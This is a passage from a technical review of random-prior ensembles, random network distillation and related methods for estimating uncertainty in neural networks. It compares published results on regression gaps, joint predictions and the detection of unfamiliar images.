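The prior wrongly rules out curves that the true function may follow, so better training would not restore the uncertainty.

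ReLU networks can be more flexible than this. In another small test, Pearce and colleagues fitted six points with a gap between −0.8 and −0.1, using anchored ensembles of ten networks with 100 hidden units. The predictions closely matched exact Bayesian inference, while two other approximate methods did poorly between the points. One likely reason is that they gave the first-layer weights and biases the same large variance, which spreads out the bends. Under that prior, about 18% of the hidden units bend inside the gap. The inputs also lay between −1 and 1, where bends are most common. A prior drawn the same way would have few bends between x = 5 and x = 10.

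### Random Fourier priors

Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ReLU prior with a sum of cosine waves, the random Fourier network:

p(x) = √(2/m) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Each of the m waves has a random phase bᵢ, uniform between 0 and 2π, and a random frequency vector ωᵢ. The entries of ωᵢ are normal with standard deviation 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the length scale. A short length scale means high frequencies, so the function changes over short distances.

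The advantage of this form is that the covariance between the prior's values at two inputs has a simple formula. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their arguments plus half the cosine of the sum. Averaging over the random phase removes the second term, and the covariance becomes the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) over the random frequencies. For normal frequencies this is

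exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The prior has variance 1 everywhere, and its values at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs move apart. With many waves, it is close to a draw from a Gaussian process with this covariance. One exact observation at distance d then leaves a fraction 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²) of the variance. For ℓ = 1, this is 6% at a distance of 0.25, 63% at a distance of 1, and almost 100% at a distance of 3. On the task with three clusters, the ensemble with random Fourier priors kept its uncertainty in the gaps, which grew with distance from the data.

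AUROC hardly shows the difference between the two priors on this task. It was 0.995 with ReLU priors and 0.997 with random Fourier priors, compared with 0.931 for the bootstrapped ensemble. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not their size, so an ensemble can get a near-perfect score even if its uncertainty has collapsed. If the standard deviation is 0.001 in the clusters and 0.01 in the gaps, where the errors are around 1, the AUROC is 1, but the error bars in the gaps are a hundred times too short and would be invisible on a plot.

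The detection task was also easy. The familiar test points lay inside the narrow clusters, very close to training points. The AUROC excluded unfamiliar points with small errors, many of which were probably next to a cluster.

The priors differ more clearly in the correlation between uncertainty and error. It was 0.393 with ReLU priors, 0.596 with random Fourier priors at ℓ = 0.25, and 0.681 at ℓ = 0.5. For the bootstrapped ensemble, it was 0.410. However, the task favoured the Fourier priors, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew the true functions from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and the same form of covariance as those priors.

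### Withholding the middle third of real data

The eight UCI datasets in the same study are a harder test, since nobody knows the right prior for them. Diaz-Bone and colleagues rescaled each input to between 0 and 1 and made ten splits per dataset. For each split, they withheld the middle third along one input, cycling through the inputs, and set aside 10% of the remaining points as familiar test data.

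Each ensemble had ten members. The bootstrapped baseline gave every training point an independent random weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. With random priors, a separate network made the predictions. The table below shows results for the bootstrapped ensemble, ReLU priors with two layers of 100 units, and random Fourier priors with ℓ = 0.25.

| Dataset | AUROC: bootstrapped | AUROC: ReLU priors | AUROC: Fourier priors | Error correlation: bootstrapped | Error correlation: ReLU priors | Error correlation: Fourier priors |
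|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.762 | 0.869 | 0.924 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Energy | 0.896 | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.487 | 0.148 | 0.068 |
| Kin8nm | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.603 | 0.104 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Naval | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.617 | 0.552 | 0.662 |
| Protein | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.779 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Power | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.907 | 0.005 | −0.012 | 0.015 |
| Wine | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.134 | 0.182 | 0.140 |
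| Yacht | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.976 | 0.565 | 0.155 | 0.147 |
| **Mean** | **0.734** | **0.749** | **0.844** | **0.304** | **0.177** | **0.176** |

ReLU priors did not clearly improve on bootstrapping for detecting the gap. Their AUROC was higher on four datasets and lower on four, and the means differ by only 0.015. Random Fourier priors beat the bootstrapped ensemble on every dataset except Energy. The Power dataset accounts for about two fifths of their average gain, but without it their mean advantage is still about 0.08.

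The length scale helps to explain the gain. If an input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the centre of the withheld third is about 0.17 from the nearest training point along that input. One exact observation at that distance leaves 36% of the prior variance if ℓ = 0.25, but only 3% if ℓ = 1. These percentages are rough because differences in the other inputs add to the distance. With ℓ = 0.5, the mean AUROC was 0.802. Shortening the length scale would eventually stop helping, because test points similar to the training data would also count as far from it.

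Some features of the design limit what these numbers can prove about random priors:

- The baseline is a bootstrapped ensemble, not a seed ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping worsened their results, so a seed ensemble might have done better.
- The trainable network that cancels the prior always had the same architecture as the prior. Changing from ReLU to Fourier priors therefore changed both networks, and a Fourier network may be less likely to carry the cancellation across a gap.
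- Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the ReLU architecture from a comparison of several sizes, and ℓ = 0.25 had the best mean AUROC of the settings they evaluated. The reported advantage may be somewhat larger than a user would get by choosing a length scale in advance.

### Detecting gaps and ranking errors

The bootstrapped ensemble, which had no priors, ranked errors best even though it had the lowest mean AUROC. Energy and Yacht account for about four fifths of its lead over the Fourier priors. On Power, no method had any real success at ranking errors.

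The errors are approximate because the true function is unknown for real data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead trained a reference network on the full dataset, including the withheld third, and measured errors against its predictions. The methods also made different errors, because the bootstrapped members made their own predictions while the random priors relied on the separate network for theirs.

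A more basic reason for the low correlations is that the random priors never used the labels, so their uncertainty would be the same if every target were 0. The bootstrapped members are trained on the labels, so they tend to disagree more where leaving out a few points changes the fit, and errors are often larger there. This also explains why they did poorly in the eleven-point test, where leaving out zeros does not change the fit.

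Ignoring the labels can be correct. In the exact formulas for linear regression and Gaussian processes, the posterior variance depends on the inputs, the noise and the prior, but not on the labels. But these formulas assume that the prior is right for the problem, including how quickly the function varies in each direction. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used the same length scale for every input, although a change of 0.2 in one input of a real dataset may matter far more than the same change in another.

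In the original method of Osband and colleagues, the network that cancels the prior also fits the labels, so the features it learns from the labels can affect where it cancels the prior outside the training data. That version might rank errors better than the separately fitted one, but its members might also lose more of their disagreement in gaps between the training data. The UCI results are not enough to determine either.

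## Joint predictions in classification

A classification ensemble's forecast for a single input is the average of its members' probabilities, so the members can disagree completely without the forecast showing it. A joint prediction for several inputs does depend on the disagreement. Most of the evidence that random priors help classifiers comes from scores for joint predictions.

### One toss and ten tosses

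Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin is fair and that another always lands the same way, but doesn't know which way. For a single toss, the forecast is 50% heads with either coin. For ten tosses of the fair coin, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has the same probability. For ten tosses of the other coin, ten heads and ten tails each have a probability of 50%, and every other sequence has a probability of 0%.

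In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues use a similar pair of coins to explain why joint predictions matter for decisions. Someone who earns a point for each head should toss the fixed coin first, keep it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Over ten tosses, this earns 7.25 points on average, compared with 5 for the fair coin alone. The forecasts for a single toss give no reason to try the fixed coin, because they are the same for both coins.

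An ensemble can represent the fair coin by having every member predict 50%, and the fixed coin by having half the members predict heads with certainty and the other half tails. If member k gives label y at input x the probability pₖ(y | x), an ensemble of M members gives the labels y₁, …, yₙ the joint probability

(1/M) Σₖ pₖ(y₁ | x₁) × … × pₖ(yₙ | xₙ)

For a joint prediction over several inputs, each member multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the individual labels, and the ensemble then averages these products over members. With one input, this is the marginal prediction, the ordinary average of the members' probabilities.

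The KL score is the average of

log [true probability of the labels / predicted probability of the labels]

over labels drawn from the true process, and lower is better. Suppose the coin in fact always lands heads. On one toss, the unanimous ensemble and the divided one both give heads 50%, so both score log 2, or 0.69. On ten tosses, the unanimous ensemble gives the true sequence a probability of 1/1,024 and scores 6.93. The divided ensemble gives it 1/2 and still scores 0.69. No forecaster who started out ignorant of the coin's direction could count on doing better, because the score compares each forecast with that of someone who knows the truth.

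*Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) explains the joint score as a measure of learning. The joint score equals the total score of a forecaster who predicts one label at a time and updates by Bayes' rule after each outcome. In the coin example, the first head rules out half the members of the divided ensemble, and the remaining members predict the other nine tosses perfectly. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that the joint score suits systems that keep learning, while the marginal score is right for a model that stays fixed after training. A hospital that classifies unrelated scans one by one with a fixed model would therefore mainly need the marginal score.

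### Problems generated by random networks

Each problem in the testbed starts with a random ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which turns a two-dimensional input into probabilities for two labels. A temperature parameter controls how noisy the labels are. Osband and colleagues draw between 1 and 1,000 training inputs from a normal distribution, train each method on them, and score its predictions on new inputs from the same distribution, both one at a time and in groups of ten. They choose each method's settings using a combination of the two scores.

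| Method | Accuracy | KL score, one input | KL score, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Seed ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with additive priors | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Hypermodel with additive prior | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A hypermodel is a network that generates the weights of another network from a random input. Langevin sampling adds noise to the training steps so that the weights move among plausible values. Langevin sampling should recover the exact posterior with unlimited computation, but even on these small problems it needed far more computation than the ensembles.

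The seed ensemble was hardly better than a single network on either score. Adding priors left the marginal score unchanged but cut the joint score by 0.34, or 25%, which closed about five sixths of the gap between the seed ensemble and Langevin sampling. The ensemble with priors typically gave the ten true labels about 1.4 times as much probability as the seed ensemble. On one problem, Osband and colleagues plotted four members of each ensemble. The seed ensemble's members had similar boundaries between the two labels, while the members with priors had clearly different ones, even though the two ensembles' average predictions mostly agreed.

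The gain came from small training sets and grew with the number of inputs in the joint prediction. With two-dimensional inputs, 100 training points are already plenty. Later testbed runs by the same research group gave similar results. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that most methods matched a well-tuned single network on marginal predictions but differed significantly on joint ones. *Epistemic Neural Networks* describes prior functions as necessary for good performance when data are scarce.

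The priors had an unusual advantage in this benchmark because Osband and colleagues drew them from the same process that generated the problems, so each member's frozen function could have been the true answer. They also set the prior scale from the temperature, which would be unknown for real data. The seed ensemble's networks had the right architecture too, but their training did nothing to preserve the variety of functions that process produces.

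Two other results suggest that an exact match is not essential. The hypermodel, whose prior networks had only 10 hidden units per layer, achieved about three quarters of the same improvement, although a hypermodel differs from an ensemble in other ways. Osband and colleagues kept the tuned settings but varied the generating networks, using seven activation functions and widths from 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint scores stayed highly correlated across these changes, whereas their marginal scores sometimes became negatively correlated. But every generator was a small random network, so this test could not show whether such priors suit photographs or medical records.

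### Repeating two inputs

Testing on ten random inputs tells us little about the quality of joint predictions when there are many possible inputs. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and each of ten tosses uses a coin picked at random, there is only about a 4% chance that any coin is tossed more than once. Without a repeat, one toss can't help predict another, so a forecaster who never learns from any toss scores as well as an ideal one.

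Inputs with many dimensions cause the same problem, since random points are rarely close enough for one label to be informative about another. Osband and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, before any training. With five or more input dimensions, even joint predictions over 10,000 inputs did not separate the ideal forecaster by a factor of two from one that always answers 50%.

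Their remedy, dyadic sampling, draws two inputs at random and fills each of the ten places in a group with one of them, chosen with equal probability. Each input appears about five times, so the score depends heavily on whether the ensemble would learn from the first few labels.

The test needs to repeat more than one input. Suppose one coin always lands heads, another always lands tails, and each appears five times. An ensemble of four members, each certain of a different combination of outcomes for the two coins, gives the true outcome a probability of 1/4 and scores 1.39. An ensemble in which every member predicts 50% scores 6.93. A third ensemble has two members, one certain that both coins land heads and one certain that both land tails. It gives the true outcome zero probability, so its score is infinite. If the test repeated only one of the coins, the third ensemble would score as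 well as the first, even though it would be useless for choosing between the coins.

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do well under dyadic sampling and badly on a much larger set of different inputs. They argue that pairs are enough for Gaussian processes, where means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution. Kirsch and colleagues object that dyadic sampling measures only how well a model updates on two fixed points at a time. They prefer a test in which the model chooses which examples to label from a dataset with many duplicates, because a model with poor joint predictions would keep choosing copies of the same example.

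In the extended testbed, inputs had 2, 10 or 100 dimensions, and the number of training points ranged from 1 to 1,000 times the dimension. With ordinary sampling, priors gave an advantage only in low dimensions, and at 100 dimensions no method differed significantly from the others. With dyadic sampling, the differences were large again. Priors again helped mainly when data were scarce, but in higher dimensions their advantage remained significant up to larger training sets.

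Both results can be correct because they concern different situations. When a system makes predictions for a group of unrelated inputs, better estimates of how their labels depend on each other help little. They help more when the system receives the same or very similar inputs again and can learn from the outcomes.

### Ten real datasets

The same study replaced the random networks with ten public datasets, from 120 measurements of iris flowers to 240,000 handwritten digits. Osband and colleagues trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples and tuned every method separately for each case. Seven methods, including ensembles with and without priors, did not differ significantly on marginal predictions. Their joint scores differed widely and correlated at 0.94 with their testbed scores. The pattern held when the analysis included only the full datasets.

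This is the best answer to the objection about matched priors, because real digits and photographs do not come from small random networks. But a correlation across seven methods is only indirect evidence about one pair of them, and the ensemble with priors could also use bootstrapping.

The scoring helps explain why a prior that contains no knowledge of images can be useful. Each image in these datasets has one fixed label, so a repeated image behaves like the fixed coin. Suppose there are two classes and an image appears five times. If one member gives the true label 90% and the other gives it 10%, the joint probability is about 0.30 and the log-loss is 1.22. If both give it 50%, the log-loss is 3.47, although the marginal prediction is 50% in both cases. With very few training examples, a random prior can improve the joint score just by making the members confident in different answers.

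### CIFAR-10 with 10 to 50,000 images

Dwaracherla and colleagues separated the effect of the prior from that of bootstrapping. On testbed problems with 100 input dimensions, they compared ensembles of 100 networks with a single network and found no significant difference in marginal predictions. On dyadic joint scores, the seed ensemble was somewhat better than the single network, and the ensemble with priors was significantly better than the seed ensemble. Bootstrapping did not help when they tuned the settings for each problem, but it did when they used the same settings for all problems. Their priors, too, had the same architecture as the generating networks.

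Dwaracherla and colleagues used CIFAR-10 image classifiers with eleven convolutional blocks and gave each one a frozen random network with three convolutional layers. They added the frozen network's outputs to the classifier's logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and all 50,000 images, and tested on the full test set each time.

With 100 members, the two kinds of ensemble had similar marginal scores, both slightly better than a single network's. The ensemble with priors had much better joint scores, and its lead was larger with fewer training images. With 10 members, its advantage was smaller but still clear. Dwaracherla and colleagues plot these differences but give no effect sizes in the text. The comparison seems reasonably fair, since they chose the weight decay to suit the ensemble without priors and, in the 10-member test, used the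 best of four prior scales for the ensemble with priors.

A simple calculation suggests why the number of members matters. Dyadic sampling on CIFAR-10 uses two images, each from one of ten classes, so there are 100 possible pairs of labels. If every member guessed at random with complete confidence, the chance that at least one of 10 members got both labels right would be about 10%. With 100 members it would be 63%. Real members are neither random nor completely confident, but a small ensemble can still easily have no member that fits the labels.

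Kirsch and colleagues raise the same concern about using ensembles to learn without retraining, by giving more weight to the members that predicted new labels well. A small ensemble soon has no members left that fit the labels. They tested the idea with dropout, which produces many predictions from one network by randomly switching off units. Even with 10,000 such predictions, updating on five informative handwritten digits lowered accuracy by 5.7%, while retraining on them raised it by 2.0%. Joint scores therefore give credit for learning without retraining, which can fail in practice.

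### Wrong labels

In one of Dwaracherla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the ensemble with priors scored almost the same as the seed ensemble. They used all 50,000 training images and gave a quarter of those in the first five classes a random label from the other five. They trained 10 members and chose the best prior scale from a range that included zero. Bootstrapped ensembles with priors had clearly better joint scores when each member trained on a random 75% or 90% of the images, and the 90% version also improved marginal predictions.

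Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the random convolutional priors were ineffective with corrupted labels. This fits the linear theory, in which target noise matters more than the prior where data are plentiful. Bootstrapping also trains each ensemble member on a different set of wrong labels, whereas with fixed priors alone, every member fits the same ones.

Priors can still help when some labels are wrong. In a similar testbed experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues relabeled a quarter of the examples in one class as the other. Ensembles with priors still had significantly better joint scores than seed ensembles, and bootstrapping improved the scores further, mainly when the training set was not too small. The CIFAR-10 test used only 10 members and only the full training set, where priors helped least even with correct labels. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the wrong labels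 from that of the large training set.

### Test inputs unlike the training data

None of these CIFAR-10 results directly tests OOD inputs, because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The experiments with the smallest training sets come closest. Ten images drawn at random would miss three or four of the ten classes on average, so many test images would be unlike anything in the training set. But the score averages over the whole test set without comparing familiar images with unfamiliar ones, so an ensemble could improve its score if its members disagreed more on all images.

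In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) did change the test images. They attached an epinet, a small network with a trainable part and a frozen random part, to a trained image classifier and compared it with seed ensembles of up to 30 classifiers. The epinet had far better dyadic joint scores on digitally corrupted photographs and on photographs that other researchers had selected to fool a classifier, though it was hardly better than chance at detecting images from outside the training classes. Its accuracy on the photographs selected to fool a classifier was below 10%, despite the large gain in joint score. The epinet differed from the ensembles in much more than its prior.

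Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University ran a more direct and independent test in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, which is about choosing which cases to label when the existing labels cover only part of a population. One of their tasks was to predict deaths in hospital from the records of intensive-care patients. They divided the patients into 50 clusters, trained on 250 patients from the largest, and calculated dyadic joint log-loss for patients from that cluster and from more distant clusters. In another version, they made some patients more likely than others to enter the training set.

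Seed ensembles and dropout did well when the training data were representative, but their joint scores became much worse under strong selection. Most of the other methods were also sensitive to selection. On synthetic data, a Gaussian process with the correct settings did better than the neural methods when the test cluster was far away, but many methods did about equally well when it was close. These results support the claim that seeds alone are inadequate away from the data, but they do not isolate the effect of priors because the ensembles with priors also used bootstrapping.

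On the intensive-care data, prior scales between 0.1 and 1 gave the best joint scores for patients from the training cluster, while a scale of 10 was best for patients outside it. Tuning the scale on held-out patients from the training cluster would therefore give a value too small for the others.

Mittal and colleagues then retrained the models with 50 labelled cases from the distant cluster. Models with the prior scale that had worked best there before retraining improved the least, perhaps partly because they had less room to improve. On a dataset of online-shopping fraud, ensembles with priors, hypermodels and epinets all had worse joint scores on the new cluster after training on examples from it. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the models had started with too little uncertainty and became less certain as they saw more data. They did not include seed ensembles in this part of the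 experiment, so it is unclear whether the priors contributed to the problem.

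## Detecting unfamiliar images

Researchers test whether uncertainty reveals unfamiliar images by training a classifier on one kind of image, showing it images of another kind, and calculating the AUROC of its uncertainty score. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) reports that random priors outperform deep ensembles on this test and on calibration, the match between stated uncertainty and actual errors. Better joint scores, such as those on CIFAR-10, would not guarantee either result.

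### Copying a random network

The random priors of Ciosek and colleagues are not part of the classifier, unlike the additive priors in earlier sections. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random network g and freeze it.
2. Record its outputs on the training images, ignoring the labels.
3. Train a second network u to reproduce those outputs.
4. Score a new image x by the squared copying error, (u(x) − g(x))², averaged over the networks' outputs.

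If g outputs 0.70 on a familiar image and u outputs 0.69, the squared error is 0.0001. On an unfamiliar image, g might output 0.4 and u −0.3, which gives a squared error of 0.49. An ordinary classifier still assigns the labels. Exploring agents use much the same procedure, called random network distillation.

The word "conservative" in the title refers to Ciosek and colleagues' proof that their estimates never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm. They also prove that the estimates shrink to zero as data accumulate.

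The first result is easy to explain if g is drawn from a Gaussian process. Given the values of g on the training images, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean and a posterior variance v for its value at a new image. If the copying network's prediction differs from the posterior mean by d, its expected squared error is v + d², which is 0.45 when v = 0.36 and d = 0.3. However well the network is trained, its expected squared error can't be below v. Since v doesn't depend on the observed values, it is also the right variance for the real task if the same prior suits that task.

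The guarantee holds on average over random draws of g, so in a single draw u may come close to g on an unfamiliar image by chance. Even a conservative score can fail at detection, which requires the error to decrease on familiar images and stay high on others. For example, a score of 10 for every image could be conservative, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

### A comparison on four small datasets

In *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) compared random network distillation with seed ensembles while testing their own method. They used four sets of small greyscale images: clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST), letters in many typefaces (NotMNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST). Each set served in turn as the familiar one. The unfamiliar images came from the other three sets and from copies of the familiar images with changed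 brightness and contrast and blanked-out patches. The AUROC values are averages over ten random seeds.

| Familiar images | Copying error | Seed ensemble, 3 networks | Seed ensemble, 15 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.939 | 0.889 | 0.919 |
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.953 |
| NotMNIST | 0.955 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| KMNIST | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.947 |
| **Mean** | **0.944** | **0.923** | **0.940** |

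The copying error had a clearly higher average AUROC than the ensemble of three networks and a slightly higher one than the ensemble of 15. But Zanger and colleagues chose the learning rates by AUROC with FashionMNIST as the familiar set, and the copying method had a second learning rate to tune. On the other three datasets, the copying error's average was 0.011 above the three-network ensemble's and 0.001 below the 15-network ensemble's.

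This is still a good result for a method that needs only one classifier and a small pair of extra networks. It supports Ciosek and colleagues' claim when the comparison is with small ensembles, but only weakly when it is with larger ones. The ensemble of 15 also classified familiar images more accurately (97.2% versus 96.2%).

### Copying error and ensemble variance at infinite width

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that the two scores are the same in the limit of infinite width, apart from a constant factor. In that limit, training on the images X changes the copying error ε = u − g from its starting value ε₀ to

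ε(x) = ε₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ε₀(X)

where Θ is again the neural tangent kernel.

The gap between two members of a seed ensemble follows the same equation. Subtracting one member from the other cancels the labels they both fit, leaving only the starting gap and its correction. The starting gap is the difference between two independent random networks, and ε₀ is also such a difference if u and g have the same architecture. The expected squared gap between two independent members is twice their variance. Half the squared copying error therefore equals the ensemble variance on average.

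Suppose the untrained networks' outputs on one training image and one new image each have variance 1, with correlation 0.8, and training moves the output for the new image 0.8 times as far as the output for the training image. The ensemble variance at the new image is then 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the expected squared copying error is 0.72. For an image unrelated to the training image, the variance is 1 and the expected squared error is 2. The expected squared error is twice the variance for every image, so the factor of two doesn't affect AUROC.

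Copying networks usually have many outputs. At infinite width these outputs are independent even though they share hidden layers, so a copying network with m outputs estimates the variance as precisely as m + 1 separately trained networks do. The standard error of either estimate is √(2/m) times the variance, which is 100% for three networks, 38% for 15, and 9% for a copying network with 256 outputs, the number in the 2025 comparison.

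This result is compatible with the finding of He and colleagues that wide seed ensembles have too little variance, because the two results refer to different posteriors. Ciosek and colleagues take the distribution of the frozen network as the prior, and in the wide limit its covariance is K, the covariance of untrained networks. He and colleagues use Θ as the prior covariance, which gives a larger posterior variance, so a score that is conservative under K can still be too low under Θ.

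The 2026 paper also describes how to obtain that larger variance by copying. The frozen target is now the same kind of random function that He and colleagues add to each ensemble member, calculated from the copying network's gradients. The copying error is then a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, shifted to have mean zero, and adding it to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample. In a test on synthetic data with three input variables, the squared errors matched the variance of the corrected ensemble more closely as the networks became wider.

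### What could explain an advantage

The equation for the copying error also applies to additive priors. Each ensemble member starts as the sum of a trainable network and a frozen one, and training corrects this sum in the same way. If both networks have the same architecture and the prior scale is β, the variance at every input is 1 + β² times that of a seed ensemble. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the AUROC unchanged, so in this limit an additive prior of matching architecture cannot improve detection, whatever its scale. Any improvement must come from something the theorem leaves out or holds fixed.

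One possible explanation is the number of outputs. Going from three networks to 15 raised the average AUROC in the 2025 comparison from 0.923 to 0.940, so a noisy variance estimate seems to hurt detection. Random network distillation produces many outputs with little computation. But in real networks, which have limited width, outputs that share hidden layers are not independent, so 256 of them are equivalent to fewer than 257 separate networks.

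The frozen network may also differ from the classifier. In the 2025 comparison, it had one fully connected hidden layer, while the copying network and the classifier had two, and its convolutional part was narrower than the classifier's. If g has a different architecture from u, the starting error has covariance K_u + K_g, the sum of the two networks' covariances. This can change the order of the images, even at infinite width. It also lets users adapt the score to the task by choosing g.

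Real classifiers learn features, which the infinite-width theory excludes. A network trained to tell shirts from shoes can discard information that does not help distinguish them, and every member of an ensemble may learn to discard the same information. If an unfamiliar image differs from the training images only in that information, the members will agree on it. Copying a random network's output requires information about the image that predicting the label may not require, so the copying error could reveal the difference. This would fit the regression results of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, whose random priors also did not use the labels and were better at finding gaps than at ranking errors.

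The choice of score can put classifier ensembles at a further disadvantage. A common score is the entropy of the average prediction, which rises both when members disagree and when labels are ambiguous. Suppose three members each give a smudged but familiar digit a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 7. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes, although the members agree perfectly. On an unfamiliar image, they might put the chance of a 1 at 90%, 90% and 40%. The average is 73%, and the entropy is only 0.58 nats. Ranking by entropy therefore puts the familiar digit ahead of the unfamiliar image, and ranking by disagreement reverses the order. A copying error doesn't use labels, so ambiguous labels don't affect it.

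The method in the 2025 paper provides some evidence on these explanations. It estimates the variance of an infinite ensemble without training one. For a new image c, the posterior variance under Θ is Θ(c, c) minus the part that the training data remove. That part is what a network would predict at c if it were trained to output the similarity Θ(x, c) for each training image x. In the example with one training image, if Θ(c, c) is 1 and the similarity is 0.8, the data remove 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance and leave 0.36. Zanger and colleagues train a single network that takes x and c as inputs, so it works for any new image. In practice, they calculate the similarities from the last hidden layer of a frozen random network.

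When trained only on the familiar images, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.966, well above the 15-network ensemble's 0.940. It approximates an ensemble with unlimited members and no learned features, so the result suggests that ordinary ensembles do worse because they have few members, because they learn features, or both. The result doesn't show which matters more. A second version, trained on altered images, reached 0.982, but the alterations included brightness and contrast changes like those in the test.

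### Anchored and corrected ensembles

Pearce and colleagues report that anchored ensembles had an advantage over ordinary ensembles in tests that included image classification. For classification, member k minimises

Lₖ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + (1/N) Σⱼ (θₖⱼ − aₖⱼ)² / 2s²

where pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability it gives the correct label. Unlike the regression loss, this one has no noise variance, because the predicted probabilities already represent noise. That leaves only the anchor spread s to choose.

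Training with this loss can preserve more of the difference between anchors than regression does. Suppose there are nine identical training images with the same label, one weight sets the logit for that label, and s = 1. Members with anchors at 1 and −1 train to weights of about 2.04 and 1.16, so a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.88. In the regression example with nine observations, the same gap would shrink to 0.2. The gap shrinks less here because an image has little further effect on a classifier's weights once the classifier labels it confidently. A weight that the data don't affect keeps the full gap of 2 under either loss, so it contributes about five times as much variance as the trained weight, compared with 100 times in regression. This makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart, at least when each familiar direction has few examples.

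He et al. found that their corrected ensembles could outperform seed ensembles on OOD data in both classification and regression. The correction requires very little extra computation or memory. It also has a theoretical advantage over an additive prior of matching architecture. The covariance it adds, Θ − K, is generally not a multiple of K, so it can change which images get the highest uncertainty. However, the exact Bayesian interpretation holds only for squared-error training, and most image classifiers are trained with cross-entropy.

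Neither result is much evidence for or against Ciosek and colleagues' claim. Anchored and corrected ensembles get their uncertainty from disagreement between networks that predict the labels, so they could succeed where copying fails, or the reverse.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the most recent comparison on CIFAR-10, a method with a random prior did worse than a seed ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) tested several methods on ResNet-18 classifiers, a standard convolutional design, and averaged the results over three training runs. The "near" unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which, like CIFAR-10, contain small photographs of objects. The "far" images were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

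| Method | Accuracy on familiar images | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinet | 95.8% | 0.881 | 0.922 |
| Seed ensemble, 5 networks | 96.6% | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Perturb and correct, 50 members | 95.6% | 0.916 | 0.951 |

Lu and colleagues tested the epinet, a small add-on network with a frozen random part, on ImageNet photographs. When set to catch 95% of the near images, the epinet also flagged 63% of familiar images, while the seed ensemble flagged 40%.

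An epinet adds uncertainty to a single classifier, so this comparison doesn't show what a prior would do for a full ensemble. The tuning may also have hurt the epinet's results, because Quint chose all settings, including the epinet's prior scale, by log-likelihood on familiar images. Mittal and colleagues found that the best scale for familiar patients was much too small for unfamiliar ones, and the same could be true of photographs. But someone who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect has to tune on familiar ones, so Quint's procedure is realistic.

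Quint's own method resembles a random-prior ensemble. It takes one trained classifier, randomly changes the weights of one layer, and then refits the next layer so that that layer's outputs on 1,024 training images stay close to the original ones. Repeating this produces members that agree on familiar images and may disagree on others. As with a random prior, the disagreement comes from random changes that training compensates for on familiar data. Quint's method did slightly better than the seed ensemble, though with ten times as many members.

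Quint tested how much the cancelling matters on ImageNet, using a pretrained vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters. Random changes without the refitting gave AUROCs of 0.725 on near images and 0.844 on far ones, worse than using the original classifier's highest class probability (0.735 and 0.860). With the refitting, the AUROCs rose to 0.765 and 0.879. Random variation therefore improved detection only when it was suppressed on familiar images. A random prior that the trainable network fails to cancel on the training images would probably also make detection worse.

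The best detector in that test used no ensemble, only the distance between a new image's features and those of the training images. It scored 0.788 and 0.926. The ImageNet test included neither a seed ensemble nor an epinet, so it doesn't show whether priors improve on seeds in large pretrained classifiers.

### Should uncertainty reveal unfamiliar images?

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) questions the assumption behind all these tests. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. They found that even with exact inference, common architectures produce uncertainty that doesn't reliably rise away from the data, so better approximations to the posterior would not solve the problem.

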